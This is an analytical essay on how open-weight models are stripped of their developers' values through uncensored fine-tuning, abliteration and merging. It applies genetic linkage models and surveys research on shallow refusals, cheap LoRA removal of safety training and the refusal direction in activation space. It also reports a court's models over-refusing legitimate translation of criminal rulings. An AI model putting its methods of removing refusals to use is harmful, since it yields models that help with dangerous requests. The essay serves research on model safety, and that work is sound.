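# Uncensored fine-tunes, abliteration and model merging: how open models are separated from their developers' values

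## Open-weight models, their derivatives and the idea of recombination

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that encode what the model has learned, including its ability to use languages and write code, its tone, its leanings and its tendency to refuse certain requests. IBM, Google and Meta are among the companies that publish such models. Other people use them to make new models, called derivatives. The model a derivative comes from is its parent.

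Many derivatives differ from their parents only in size or in some specialised skill, but others differ in what they will agree to do. Their makers call these models uncensored and produce them either by fine-tuning (training the model a little further on new examples) or by abliteration, which edits the weights directly so that the model can no longer express the internal signal that leads to a refusal. A third operation, merging, computes the weights of one model from those of two or more others. All three are cheap. The blogger chrissarmstrong says that creating a large language model costs millions of dollars or more, while renting a machine to fine-tune a small one costs a few dollars.

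A developer who publishes weights therefore releases both a capability that was very expensive to build and a set of values that others can alter cheaply. The discussion below considers whether those values remain with the capability after release.

### How a model comes by its abilities and its values

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This stage accounts for most of the model's knowledge and most of its cost. A pretrained model mostly just continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in documents.

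Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on sample requests paired with the kind of answer the developer wants. Preference optimisation often comes next. It uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and makes the model more likely to produce the better kind. Some of the samples show an assistant declining a request, so post-training also teaches the model to refuse.

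*Value Drifts* (2025) traces when a model acquires its values during post-training, inferring them from the stances the model takes. Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, which pulled the model's stances towards the distribution of values in the training examples. This effect persisted through the later stages. Preference optimisation on widely used datasets changed the values little or not at all, which the study attributes to the preferred and rejected answers expressing nearly the same values. When the researchers made synthetic pairs with a wide gap in values, preference optimisation did override the values set by supervised fine-tuning, with results that depended on the algorithm.

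The finding suggests, but does not prove, that a model's values can be detached from it. If those values come largely from one set of examples, applied late in training and at modest cost, then someone with a copy of the weights and a different set of examples can plausibly give it different values in the same way. However, how values get into a model does not determine how cleanly they can be removed, and a pretrained model has already learned from text full of people's opinions, so it is not blank to begin with.

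### What open weights permit

Open-weight models are usually contrasted with closed models. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, an analysis of terrorist misuse of AI, defines a closed model as one that users can reach only through its developer's own interface. The developer can update, restrict or withdraw the model, and can see who is using it and for what. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on, and nobody can recall it.

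A developer who finds a fault in a closed model's behaviour can correct it for every user at once. With an open-weight model, the developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people download it, while the old version and everything made from it stay in circulation. Users who run the weights alone also bypass the filters a company uses to screen requests and answers, leaving only whatever values post-training put into the weights.

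The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in capability.

People mostly share and download open models through model hubs, which are searchable websites that store models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, the largest hub. Each model there has a page with a download count, tags and usually a description called a model card. One kind of tag identifies the model's parent, and the researchers followed these tags to draw family trees.

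One of their examples is the tree that grew from IBM's Granite 3.1, which contains the original model and 146 derivatives. Eighteen of these came directly from IBM's model. Five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantizations, which are compressed copies that store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own, and these extended the tree to a fifth generation. IBM was not involved in making most of these models. Because the trees rely on tags, they omit any derivative whose uploader does not name its parent.

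### Capability, refusals and values

Discussions of uncensored models often conflate capability, refusal and values, which can vary separately. Capability is what a model can do when it tries, as measured by tests of knowledge, reasoning or skill. A model refuses when it declines a request that it could carry out. Values are the model's stable dispositions about what to do, favour, judge or decline, and refusals are one part of them.

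A model that declines to explain how to pick a lock may have learned how from locksmiths' manuals in its training data, or it may not know. If it does not know, removing the refusal yields a confident but useless answer. Counting how often a model complies does not distinguish these cases. The benchmark behind the Combating Terrorism Center analysis therefore compares models on both disposition (roughly, whether the model goes along with a request) and operational uplift (whether the answer would help somebody carry out an attack).

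The distinction between refusals and the rest of a model's values gets less attention. A model that has stopped refusing can still lean to one side in a political argument, hedge about medical advice, and flatter the user or decline to. It can explain how to pick a lock and add that one should have the owner's permission. These habits aren't refusals, but the developer may have trained each of them in deliberately. Counting refusals before and after a model is altered therefore doesn't measure how much of the developer's values has been lost. *Value Drifts* looks at stances, so it measures a different part of a model's values than a compliance test does.

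### The hypothesis

Suppose that people choose a model because it writes the best code or runs well on a laptop, and give little thought to the opinions its developer instilled. The values of the most capable developers would still spread, because they come in the same file as the capabilities. A country or company that built the best open model would therefore export its values to people who never asked for them.

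The hypothesis is that a developer's values spread along with a model's capabilities only while the values are hard to remove. Once anyone can easily remove them and keep the capabilities, a model's success no longer helps its developer's values spread. Whether they spread or fade then depends on the values themselves, such as whether users like them.

Population geneticists have studied the same situation for half a century. In *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974) considered a new, advantageous version of a gene, or allele, that spreads until every member of the population has it. A neighbouring gene has two alleles that make no difference to survival. The one that happened to be beside the advantageous allele when it arose gets "a lift in frequency", while the other declines.

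What limits the lift is recombination, the shuffling by which offspring receive one gene from one parent and its neighbour from the other. Maynard Smith and Haigh worked out how much of the rival survives. Let s be the advantage of the favoured allele per generation, r the rate at which recombination separates the neighbours, and p₀ the frequency at which the favoured allele starts. When the spread is over, the rival keeps a fraction of its old frequency that is roughly

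(r / s) × ln(1 / p₀),

so long as the result is small. In a population of a million with s at 10 per cent, their exact calculation leaves the rival with under 3 per cent of its former frequency if r is 0.02 per cent. Raise r to 0.5 per cent, still only a twentieth of s, and the rival keeps about half.

For models, the rival allele stands for any values other than the developer's, and the outcome depends on how fast people abandon weaker models for the new one relative to how fast they strip the developer's values out of it. If the first is much faster, those values become much more common. This can happen even when the values are easy to remove, provided the new model spreads quickly enough. The formula also assumes that the passenger is neutral, meaning that the values don't affect which models people choose. If they do, selection acts on the values directly, and a further tool, the Price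 equation, is needed to separate that effect from changes between parent and derivative.

### Linkage and its decay

To say how firmly values are attached to capability in a whole population of models, one needs a measure. Let p(A) be the share of models that are capable, p(B) the share that carry the developer's values, and p(AB) the share that do both. If the traits had nothing to do with each other, p(AB) would simply be the product of the other two shares. Linkage is the departure from that product:

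D = p(AB) − p(A)p(B).

Zero means that knowing a model to be capable gives no information about its values. A positive D means that the two go together more often than chance would have it. (Geneticists call this quantity linkage disequilibrium and keep the word linkage for genes on the same chromosome. Models have no chromosomes, so the shorter word can serve for the association.)

Now let the population renew itself in rounds. In each round a share 1 − r of the new models take both traits from the same source, and among these the combination AB is as common as it was before. The remaining share r take capability from one source and values from another, picked independently, and among these the combination occurs with frequency p(A)p(B). Adding the two groups gives

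new p(AB) = (1 − r) p(AB) + r p(A)p(B).

Subtract p(A)p(B) from both sides and what is left is D₁ = (1 − r)D₀. Each round removes the same proportion, so after t rounds

D_t = D₀(1 − r)^t.

If half of all models are capable and exactly those models carry the developer's values, then p(A), p(B) and p(AB) are all 0.5, and D₀ is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, the highest value D can take. With r = 0.1, one new model in ten draws its values from a source unrelated to its capability. Half of the linkage is gone by the seventh round, and after ten rounds (0.9)^10, or about 35 per cent, remains, which makes D about 0.087. The rate matters far more than the mere possibility of separation, since at r = 0.01 D would still be 0.226 after ten rounds.

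Geneticists use the same expression to search for disease genes. *Linkage disequilibrium measures for fine-scale mapping of disease loci are revisited* applies it to a disease allele that first arose beside a particular marker, and lists the conditions it requires: complete linkage at the start, constant allele frequencies, and a rate that does not change between generations. Each of these conditions is doubtful for AI models.

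### Merging, fine-tuning and the limits of the comparison

Several people noticed early that fine-tuning and merging open models resembles evolution. When Hugging Face listed about 79,000 text-generation models, chrissarmstrong compared its users' practices with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Fine-tuning supplies variation, merging passes traits to the next generation, and people's preferences determine which models are fine-tuned and merged again. The post draws on Dan Hendrycks's 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, whose thesis is still disputed. On the forum LessWrong, bturtel starts from the same three conditions and Richard Dawkins's idea of a replicator, which is anything that gets copied, and counts AI models as replicators.

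Contrary to the account in the blog post, inheritance does not require merging, because a fine-tuned model already gets nearly all of its traits from its single parent. Merging combines traits from separate lines, which is recombination proper. Laufer and colleagues make the same distinction, likening fine-tuning to asexual reproduction and merging to sexual reproduction "with two or more parents". They find that merges are considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative.

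Engineers have also applied the biological analogy directly. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) describes a method in which a person picks the source models and an evolutionary search looks for the best way to combine them. Two widely used software packages later adopted it. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) treats each merge as a crossover, the genetic term for an exchange between two parents' chromosomes, and adds a rule for choosing which models to pair, on the ground that merging works best between models that differ. An algorithm does the selecting in both methods, whereas on a model hub people do it by downloading some models and ignoring others.

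Fine-tuning for compliance and abliteration each start from a single parent model. Somebody picks out a trait and changes it, which is closer to deliberate mutation than to recombination. This also weakens linkage, in the simplest case by the same formula: if a tenth of the models that carry the values lose them in each round, D falls by a tenth each round. But recombination moves the values between models without destroying them, so the capable models lose them and other models gain them until both groups carry them equally often, whereas one-way removal reduces the share of models that carry them towards zero. The two right-hand columns of the table both start from the example above, with a rate of 0.1.

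| Rounds | Linkage D | Capable models that carry the values, if traits are exchanged | Capable models that carry the values, if they are only removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.148 | 80% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.087 | 67% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.030 | 56% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 50% | under 1% |

So D alone is a poor measure of whether a developer's values survive. After fifty rounds it is practically zero in both cases, yet half of the capable models still carry the values in one case and almost none do in the other. Recombination also cannot restore an allele once a hitch-hiking rival has completely displaced it, whereas an editor with a copy of the weights can still strip the values from a model that everybody already uses.

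Merging departs from the textbook in a different way, because people merge models they already think are good, whereas the textbook assumes that parents meet at random. In the worked example every capable model carries the values, so merging only capable models would always produce the same combination. Fine-tuning or abliteration must first produce a capable model without the values. After that, merging can carry the alteration into other lines of descent. Merging also blends the parents' weights, so a merged model can end up with a trait at half strength, whereas a child receives each gene whole from one parent or the other.

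People who fine-tune the same model tend to change it in similar ways. Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of one parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent, the opposite of what random mutation would produce. They compared the models' descriptive data, such as licence, language and task, rather than their behaviour, so the finding leaves open whether the models' values also change in similar ways.

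Developers also keep publishing new parent models, each with its capability and values still linked. Suppose that in every round such models, with the full linkage of 0.25, replace a tenth of the population, while r stays at 0.1. D then stops falling at about 0.13, roughly half its starting value. A population can therefore show steady linkage while people separate capability from values at a constant rate, because new models keep arriving. Upload counts may also differ from actual use, since a count of models gives an abandoned upload the same weight as one that a million people run. The shares in the formula mean something different if they are based on downloads instead.

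The largest simplification is using B for all of a developer's values, as if they were a single trait that is either present or absent. A model's refusals, political leanings and candour may each separate from its capability at a different rate, so D can be near zero for refusals and close to its maximum for the other traits. Refusals are the trait that makers of uncensored models set out to remove, and they have built special tools to do it.

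## Removing refusals by fine-tuning and by editing the weights

Refusals are easy to remove because developers add them late in training without erasing the model's underlying knowledge, and because they mostly change how an answer begins. Removing them therefore doesn't require teaching the model anything new. Fine-tuning and abliteration can both remove refusals, but they differ in what else they change.

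### Why refusals come off easily

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed that much of a model's refusal behaviour sits in the first few tokens. When they gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models, Meta's Llama 2 began 96.1 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma began 96.7 per cent with "I am unable".

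The researchers then took the pretrained versions of these models, which had never learned to refuse, and supplied the first words of their answers. Without a supplied opening, pretrained Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions. When its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 per cent. Gemma's fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. The models had learned in pretraining that helpful instructions seldom follow an apology, so safety training could get most of its effect just by making them likely to open with one.

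The chat models seem to have taken this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the chat and pretrained versions gave to each token of a harmful answer. The two differed a great deal over the first few tokens and much less after that, so a chat model that gets past the opening continues much as the pretrained model would. The researchers attribute this to the training material, because people who write sample answers don't write ones that start to help and then refuse. Reinforcement learning has a similar limitation because it scores answers that the model itself produces, and a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful continuations that would receive a low score.

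Fine-tuning on harmful examples quickly undoes the effect of safety training. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 1.5 per cent of the test instructions before fine-tuning, 22.4 per cent after two updates to its weights, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

These models are now old. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow in this sense, but it cites the 2024 result for the claim. Its own measurements are of models trained with the defence it proposes, in which the changes spread over a longer stretch of text.

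Research on adding refusals also suggests that they are superficial. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, tend to get worse at reasoning when developers train all their weights to add refusals, a loss researchers call the safety tax. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) instead used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a comparatively small set of numbers to add to them. This produced refusals while avoiding the safety tax. If a small addition can make a model refuse without harming its reasoning, a small change can plausibly remove the refusals.

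In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, directly tested whether a model's knowledge survives the removal of its refusals. They removed the refusals from Llama 3 models ranging from one billion to 405 billion parameters, then gave the models multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The researchers also measured the probability of each answer letter instead of using a written answer, so that a refusal could not hide the model's knowledge. Scores ranged from about 55 per cent for the smallest model to about 85 per cent for the largest, and removing the refusals did not change them significantly. Compliance with dangerous requests rose from under 5 per cent in most of the original models to as much as 95 per cent.

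The researchers multiplied each model's knowledge score by its compliance rate to estimate how much help it would give someone who asked. A model that knows 85 per cent of the answers and complies with 5 per cent of requests scores 0.04. At 95 per cent compliance, it scores 0.81, while a small model that knows 55 per cent of the answers scores 0.52 at the same rate. Refusals therefore make a bigger difference in larger models. The researchers acknowledge that the product is a rough proxy, because a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones used to test its knowledge. Guessing would also earn 25 per cent on a test with four options, which inflates the small models' scores most.

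### The uncensored fine-tunes of 2023

Hobbyists made the first well-known uncensored language models, most of which had never learned to refuse. Eric Hartford, who made some of them, explains in his 2023 blog post *Uncensored Models* that other open models of the time refused requests because their developers had trained them on answers written by ChatGPT. Along with ChatGPT's helpfulness, the models picked up its refusals and its general outlook, which Hartford describes as aligned with American popular culture and law and as having a liberal and progressive bias.

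OpenAI's values had therefore reached other developers' models through text, without anyone copying OpenAI's weights. To remove those values, the makers of uncensored models filtered refusals and biased answers out of the training data and trained a pretrained model on what remained. This approach fits the finding in *Value Drifts* that supervised fine-tuning sets most of a model's values. The finding also suggests a limit to filtering, because a slant in an otherwise helpful answer is harder to spot than a refusal. A filtered dataset probably still carries some of the outlook of the model that wrote it.

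Hartford gives several arguments for making such models. One, based on ownership, is that a model running on someone's own computer should answer when asked, just as a toaster toasts when its owner wants. Another, which he calls composability, is that people who want to choose a model's values need to start with an instruction-following model that has none.

Hartford also published a reply titled *gpt 4s rebuttal to uncensored models*. It objects that an AI model, unlike a toaster, can have far-reaching effects on society, so some accountability is needed. It adds that filtering a dataset is a technical answer to a partly ethical and legal question.

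A few updates were enough to override Llama 2's refusals, which weakens the argument from composability, because that argument assumes existing refusals make it harder to give a model new values. Someone who wants to replace a developer's values can apparently start from the developer's finished chat model, and people soon did so.

### The falling cost of removal

Before releasing Llama 2-Chat, Meta trained it for safety and red-teamed it extensively, with testers trying to provoke harmful behaviour so that Meta could train against it. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, undid this safety training with one graphics processor and a budget of less than $200. Their version of the largest model (70 billion parameters) refused about 1 per cent of the requests in two sets of harmful instructions and kept its abilities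 on two general benchmarks.

Nine months later, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported far lower costs. Removing the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took 45 minutes and cost under $2.50, while the 8-billion-parameter version took five minutes and cost under 50 cents. Newer training methods cut the computation by a further factor of three to five. The paper estimates that removing a model's safety training took hundreds of hours of processor time in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The dollar figures cover only computing, not the skill and time of the person who does the work.

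Most users don't have to pay that much, because someone only has to do the work once for each model. The change fits in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone can add to their own copy of Llama 3. In the population model, then, cost barely limits how fast refusals can separate from capability, and the number of people who want to separate them matters more.

Users can also get round a model's refusals without changing its weights by jailbreaking it, which means wording a request to trick the model into answering. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) stresses that this differs from uncensoring, because a jailbreak takes some expertise to write and the provider may patch it, whereas a change to the weights is permanent and is kept when the file is copied. The study tested 20 publicly available modified models on unsafe requests about topics such as election disinformation, crime and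 evading regulations. They complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests on average, compared with 19.2 per cent for unmodified models, and the small models complied about as readily as the large ones. The label "uncensored" on a model's page therefore usually describes its refusals accurately.

### The refusal direction

Abliteration needs no training on examples of compliance. It relies on a discovery about what happens inside a model when it refuses.

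At each step as it processes text, a model holds its current state as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in this space is a pattern in which some numbers go up and others go down, in fixed proportions. The further the arrow reaches in that direction, the more strongly the pattern is present. Researchers have found directions that correspond to a text's sentiment, its language and many other properties.

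Dombrowski and colleagues trace abliteration to 2024 work by Arditi and colleagues, who looked for the pattern associated with refusal by comparing a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, which they called the refusal direction. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, refusal depended on this one direction, and blocking it mostly stopped the models from refusing.

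Simple geometry explains why the rest of the model can survive. Call the model's activations x and the refusal direction r, where r has a length of 1. To find how much of the pattern x contains, multiply each number in x by the matching number in r and add up the results, which gives x·r. Removing the pattern means subtracting exactly that amount of it:

x′ = x − (x·r) r.

In a toy model with three activations, x might be (4, 3, 12) and r might be (0.6, 0.8, 0). Then x·r is 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, and subtracting 4.8r from x gives x′ = (1.12, −0.84, 12), which contains none of the refusal pattern. The third number is unchanged because r is zero there, and the vector's length falls only from 13 to about 12.1.

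A real model has far more activations at each step. If it has 4,096, the refusal direction is one of 4,096 independent directions, and deleting it removes on average about 0.02 per cent of a randomly chosen pattern's squared length. Patterns at right angles to the refusal direction are unchanged.

But the patterns a model uses for arithmetic or French grammar are not random, and some may partly overlap with refusal. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A pattern whose cosine with the refusal direction is c keeps √(1 − c²) of its length after the deletion, which is 99.5 per cent for a cosine of 0.1 and 87 per cent for 0.5. So abliteration damages an ability less when the patterns it depends on are closer to right angles with the refusal direction, and only testing can show how close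 they are.

Abliteration alters the weights so that no part of the model can add anything in the refusal direction. This has the same effect as subtracting that direction from the model's activations at every step. The edited model has the same design as the original, and people can copy, compress, fine-tune or merge it like any other.

Refusal thus depends mostly on only the first few tokens of an answer, and on only one direction in an activation space with thousands of dimensions. Neither fact implies the other, since a behaviour that runs through a whole answer could still depend on a single direction. But the two are connected, because a model that cannot form the signal for refusal is unlikely to open with an apology.

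### One direction or several

Later work has found that the single direction is a simplification. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that refusal in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families is controlled by regions of the activation space shaped like cones, with up to five dimensions. A cone here is a bundle of directions, each of which strengthens refusal, as does any mixture that adds them in positive amounts. This complicates the theory more than the practice, because deleting five dimensions out of several thousand could still leave most of the model unchanged.

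*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) separates refusals into 11 kinds and computes a direction for each. The cosine between two of these directions is typically 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees), and a few pairs are nearly perpendicular. By the formula above, for a typical pair, deleting one direction would leave the other with 80 to 92 per cent of its length. One might therefore expect abliteration to remove one kind of refusal and leave most of the others.

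When the researchers pushed a model's activations along any of the 11 directions, they got nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. They explain this by breaking the activations down into smaller recurring features. All kinds of refusal share a core set of features, and each kind also has some of its own, which affect the style of the refusal. This shared core would explain why deleting a single direction works, because each direction includes part of it. They also found that several components of refusal remained after the deletion, so an abliterated model can keep parts of its refusal mechanism even if it hardly ever refuses.

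### The price in capability

The clearest measurements of abliteration's drawbacks come from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, where clerks and magistrates use AI models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. Criminal rulings often describe violent and sexual offences in detail, and the models sometimes refuse to process them or add a content warning. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, built a test from 100 of the most severe passages in the court's published rulings. They put each passage into German, French, Italian and English and varied the task and the language of the instruction to produce 5,200 prompts.

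Of five open-weight models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters refused 7.2 per cent of the summaries and 6.4 per cent of the translations. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS refused 14.7 and 7.0 per cent, while Alibaba's Qwen3 never refused. Llama declined 13.6 per cent of translations into French but only 1.9 per cent of those into German, which the researchers take as a sign that developers apply safety training unevenly across languages. The same prompt could also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

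The researchers first gave Llama a standing instruction saying it was an assistant at the court, which halved refusals on a sample of prompts. Abliteration cut the average refusal rate across both tasks from 6.8 per cent to zero. Translation quality, which three other AI models scored from 1 to 5, fell by between 0.01 and 0.09 points. Summaries may have improved, since the edited model kept important details of an offence that the original sometimes left out, but the AI judges did not agree well on this.

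The team also ran both versions of Llama through standard tests.

| Test | What it measures | Original Llama 3.3 | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of academic and professional subjects | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense about everyday situations | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 92.0 | 92.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular falsehoods | 71.5 | 64.4 |
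| XSTest | Refusing harmless requests that look harmful (lower is better) | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| HarmBench | Complying with harmful requests (lower is safer) | 14.5 | 55.5 |

Scores for knowledge, common sense and instruction-following changed by less than one point, but TruthfulQA fell by 7.1. A model can do well on TruthfulQA partly by being cautious about what it asserts, so the drop may reflect a change in disposition as well as a loss of ability, although the benchmark is usually treated as a test of capability.

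The rise on HarmBench is much larger than any of the losses. The court needed a model that would translate descriptions of crimes, but the edit also made the model far more willing to help commit them. A publicly available abliterated version of the same Llama model, made by somebody else, complied with even more of the harmful requests, 82.5 per cent. Wuhrmann and colleagues had tuned their edit to the court's own material, which may be why their model still refused more often. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the reason is uncertain, but the comparison suggests that edits can weaken refusals to different degrees.

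Other edited models have lost the most in mathematics. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, measured three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters before and after abliteration with three tools. One tool searches automatically for a good edit, and the other two make a single pass. MMLU and HellaSwag scores fell by less than one point on average with every tool. Results on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school arithmetic problems, varied much more.

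| Model | GSM8K score before | After the searching tool | After the two single-pass tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6% | 40.1% | 43.6% and 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | 48.4% | 47.6% and 48.3% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 70.9% | 52.1% | 72.4% and 70.5% |

Yi's fall of almost 19 points with the searching tool is far larger than the margin of error, which is about 2.5 points either way for each score. The apparent gain of 1.5 points with one of the other tools could be chance. Young suggests that the parts of a model that handle mathematics may overlap with those that handle refusal. A more general explanation is that a small disturbance has several chances to cause a mistake in a problem with several steps, but only one in a multiple-choice question.

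Yi kept its mathematical ability with the single-pass tools, so editing the refusal direction does not always damage a model's arithmetic. These gentler edits may have preserved that ability because they removed fewer refusals, rather than because they were less clumsy. Young counted the remaining refusals only for the searching tool, so his results can't rule this out. He also ran each edit once, and three small models are too few to say how common a loss like Yi's is.

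In a larger and newer set of results, the usual loss of capability is smaller. Across the 42 edited models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), the average change in capability scores ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. An average over several tests can hide a large fall in one of them, and Yi's fall would have been partly hidden by its good results on other tests. Even so, most people would not notice a difference of this size in ordinary use, so the loss of capability alone gives them little reason to choose the original model, with its refusals, over an abliterated copy.

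### What fine-tuning and abliteration disturb

Fine-tuning and abliteration both leave a model's knowledge largely intact, but fine-tuning seems to do more harm to its writing. Dombrowski and colleagues gave their Llama 3 models 100 harmless trivia questions to answer in their own words and had another AI model rate the answers. Fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. Abliterated models scored about the same as the originals.

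Quality fell both in the models fine-tuned on harmful requests with compliant answers and in those fine-tuned only on safe material, so removing the refusals does not fully explain the loss. The more likely cause is fine-tuning on a small set of examples, which can make a model imitate the style of those examples, whatever their subject. Abliteration gives the model no sample answers to imitate.

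These results may be consistent with those of Lermen and colleagues, whose fine-tuned Llama 2 kept its scores on general benchmarks. The fine-tuned models in the FAR.AI study also did as well as the originals on multiple-choice questions, and the damage appeared only when they had to write. A maker who checks a new model only against multiple-choice tests could miss it. Fine-tuning on more and better examples might avoid the damage, since developers' own post-training is largely fine-tuning and makes models more useful.

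Fine-tuning can also give a model a new manner, field of expertise or set of opinions while removing its refusals. Abliteration only removes behavior, so it suits someone who dislikes a developer's refusals but likes everything else about the model. Someone who wants to replace the developer's values with others has to fine-tune the model instead. Fine-tuned and abliterated models may therefore have quite different values even when they refuse equally rarely.

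Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, when someone is only trying to make a model better at a particular job. Qi and colleagues point to earlier findings that training even on harmless material can make a model less safe.

### What a model does once it stops refusing

A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request has not necessarily helped with it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* applies two automatic classifiers to the answers that abliterated models gave when they did not refuse. One classifier labelled 75.1 per cent of these answers harmful and the other 55.8 per cent. Even by the stricter classifier's count, 16.8 per cent of all the abliterated models' responses were neither refusals nor harmful.

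The classifiers differ by almost 20 points, which is a reason for caution about any single figure for harmful compliance, including the 55.5 per cent for the Swiss court's model. For the same reason, a refusal rate near zero does not prove that the safety training is entirely gone. In a mild example from the court, Llama never refused to translate or summarise a ruling after abliteration, but it still attached a warning to 5.1 per cent of its outputs, compared with 7.9 per cent before.

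## Which of a model's values remain when refusals are removed

The Swiss court's Llama still produced warnings after abliteration, which suggests that part of Meta's safety training remained after the refusals were removed. How much of a developer's values usually remains matters for the hypothesis, because if uncensored models keep most of them, those values continue to spread with capability, even in copies that refuse nothing.

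Removing a model's refusals might only stop it from refusing, might also unintentionally shift its other dispositions, or might change its whole character, so that it judges, advises and argues like a different model. A change of character is plausible because training on a narrow task can shift a model's behaviour broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code disturbed its answers to a personality questionnaire more than fine-tuning on secure code did.

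Telling these outcomes apart requires paired tests, in which testers ask the original model and its uncensored version the same questions. Ideally, the original answers every question. If it refuses some, testers cannot easily tell whether the model's opinions changed or it simply began answering.

### A task that no model refuses

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tests the common claim that abliteration removes refusal and leaves everything else alone, using a task that gives a model nothing to refuse. Fafuła runs a simulated investment fund on the Warsaw Stock Exchange in which AI models play analysts, debaters and managers. He kept the analysts' briefs and the debates the same and changed only the model that makes the decision. That model read the material on a company, predicted whether its share price would rise or fall, and gave a time horizon, a confidence between 0 and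 1, and a one-sentence criticism of its own decision.

The models were Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion, and an abliterated version of each by huihui-ai, which maintains the largest public catalogue of such models. Each model made five decisions a week on each of 60 companies for 18 weeks, a total of 5,400 per model and 21,600 in all.

The two original models completed their 10,800 decisions without refusing once, so any difference between an original and its edited version is a side effect of the editing. Because weekly share price movements are close to random, no model could do well through skill, and a steady difference between two models therefore reflects inclination.

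| Measure | Gemma, change after abliteration | Qwen, change after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "up" calls | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of self-criticism | from 3.68 to 2.73 | from 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Calls with a one-week horizon | almost none (nearly all calls in both) | from about 95% to about 55% |

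Both edited models were more optimistic than their originals, by more than chance would explain. The 95 per cent intervals for the increase are 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 points for Qwen. Stated confidence moved in opposite directions in the two models.

Both versions of each model received the same evidence, so the Polish market's rise over the period cannot account for the gap. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell (9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen). The edited models followed instructions almost as well as the originals. The two versions of Qwen matched on all of Fafuła's checks. The edited Gemma was noticeably worse on only one, giving a concrete price or level for what would change its assessment in 85 per cent of cases, down from 95. It did better than the original in rising weeks and worse in falling ones, so the extra optimism did not reflect better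 judgement.

Fafuła had to take unusual care over how the models were packaged. In a pilot, he compared an original and an abliterated model that had been compressed with different tools, and the results suggested that abliteration removes doubt. When he used uncompressed models, Gemma's stated doubt increased instead. He then found that the edited Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions, so he discarded that run and repeated it. Anyone who casually compares an original model with an uncensored one may be measuring packaging differences like these.

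He had registered three predictions before collecting the data. The prediction about optimism held. The second, that edited models would less often give a confidence of 0.45 or below, failed because hardly any decision by any model fell that low. When he raised the threshold to 0.60 after seeing the data, Gemma's share of low-confidence decisions was 16 per cent before editing and 30 per cent after, the opposite of what he had predicted. The third was that edited models would use fewer words expressing uncertainty. They did, but he treats this result as exploratory because he had not fixed the list of words beforehand.

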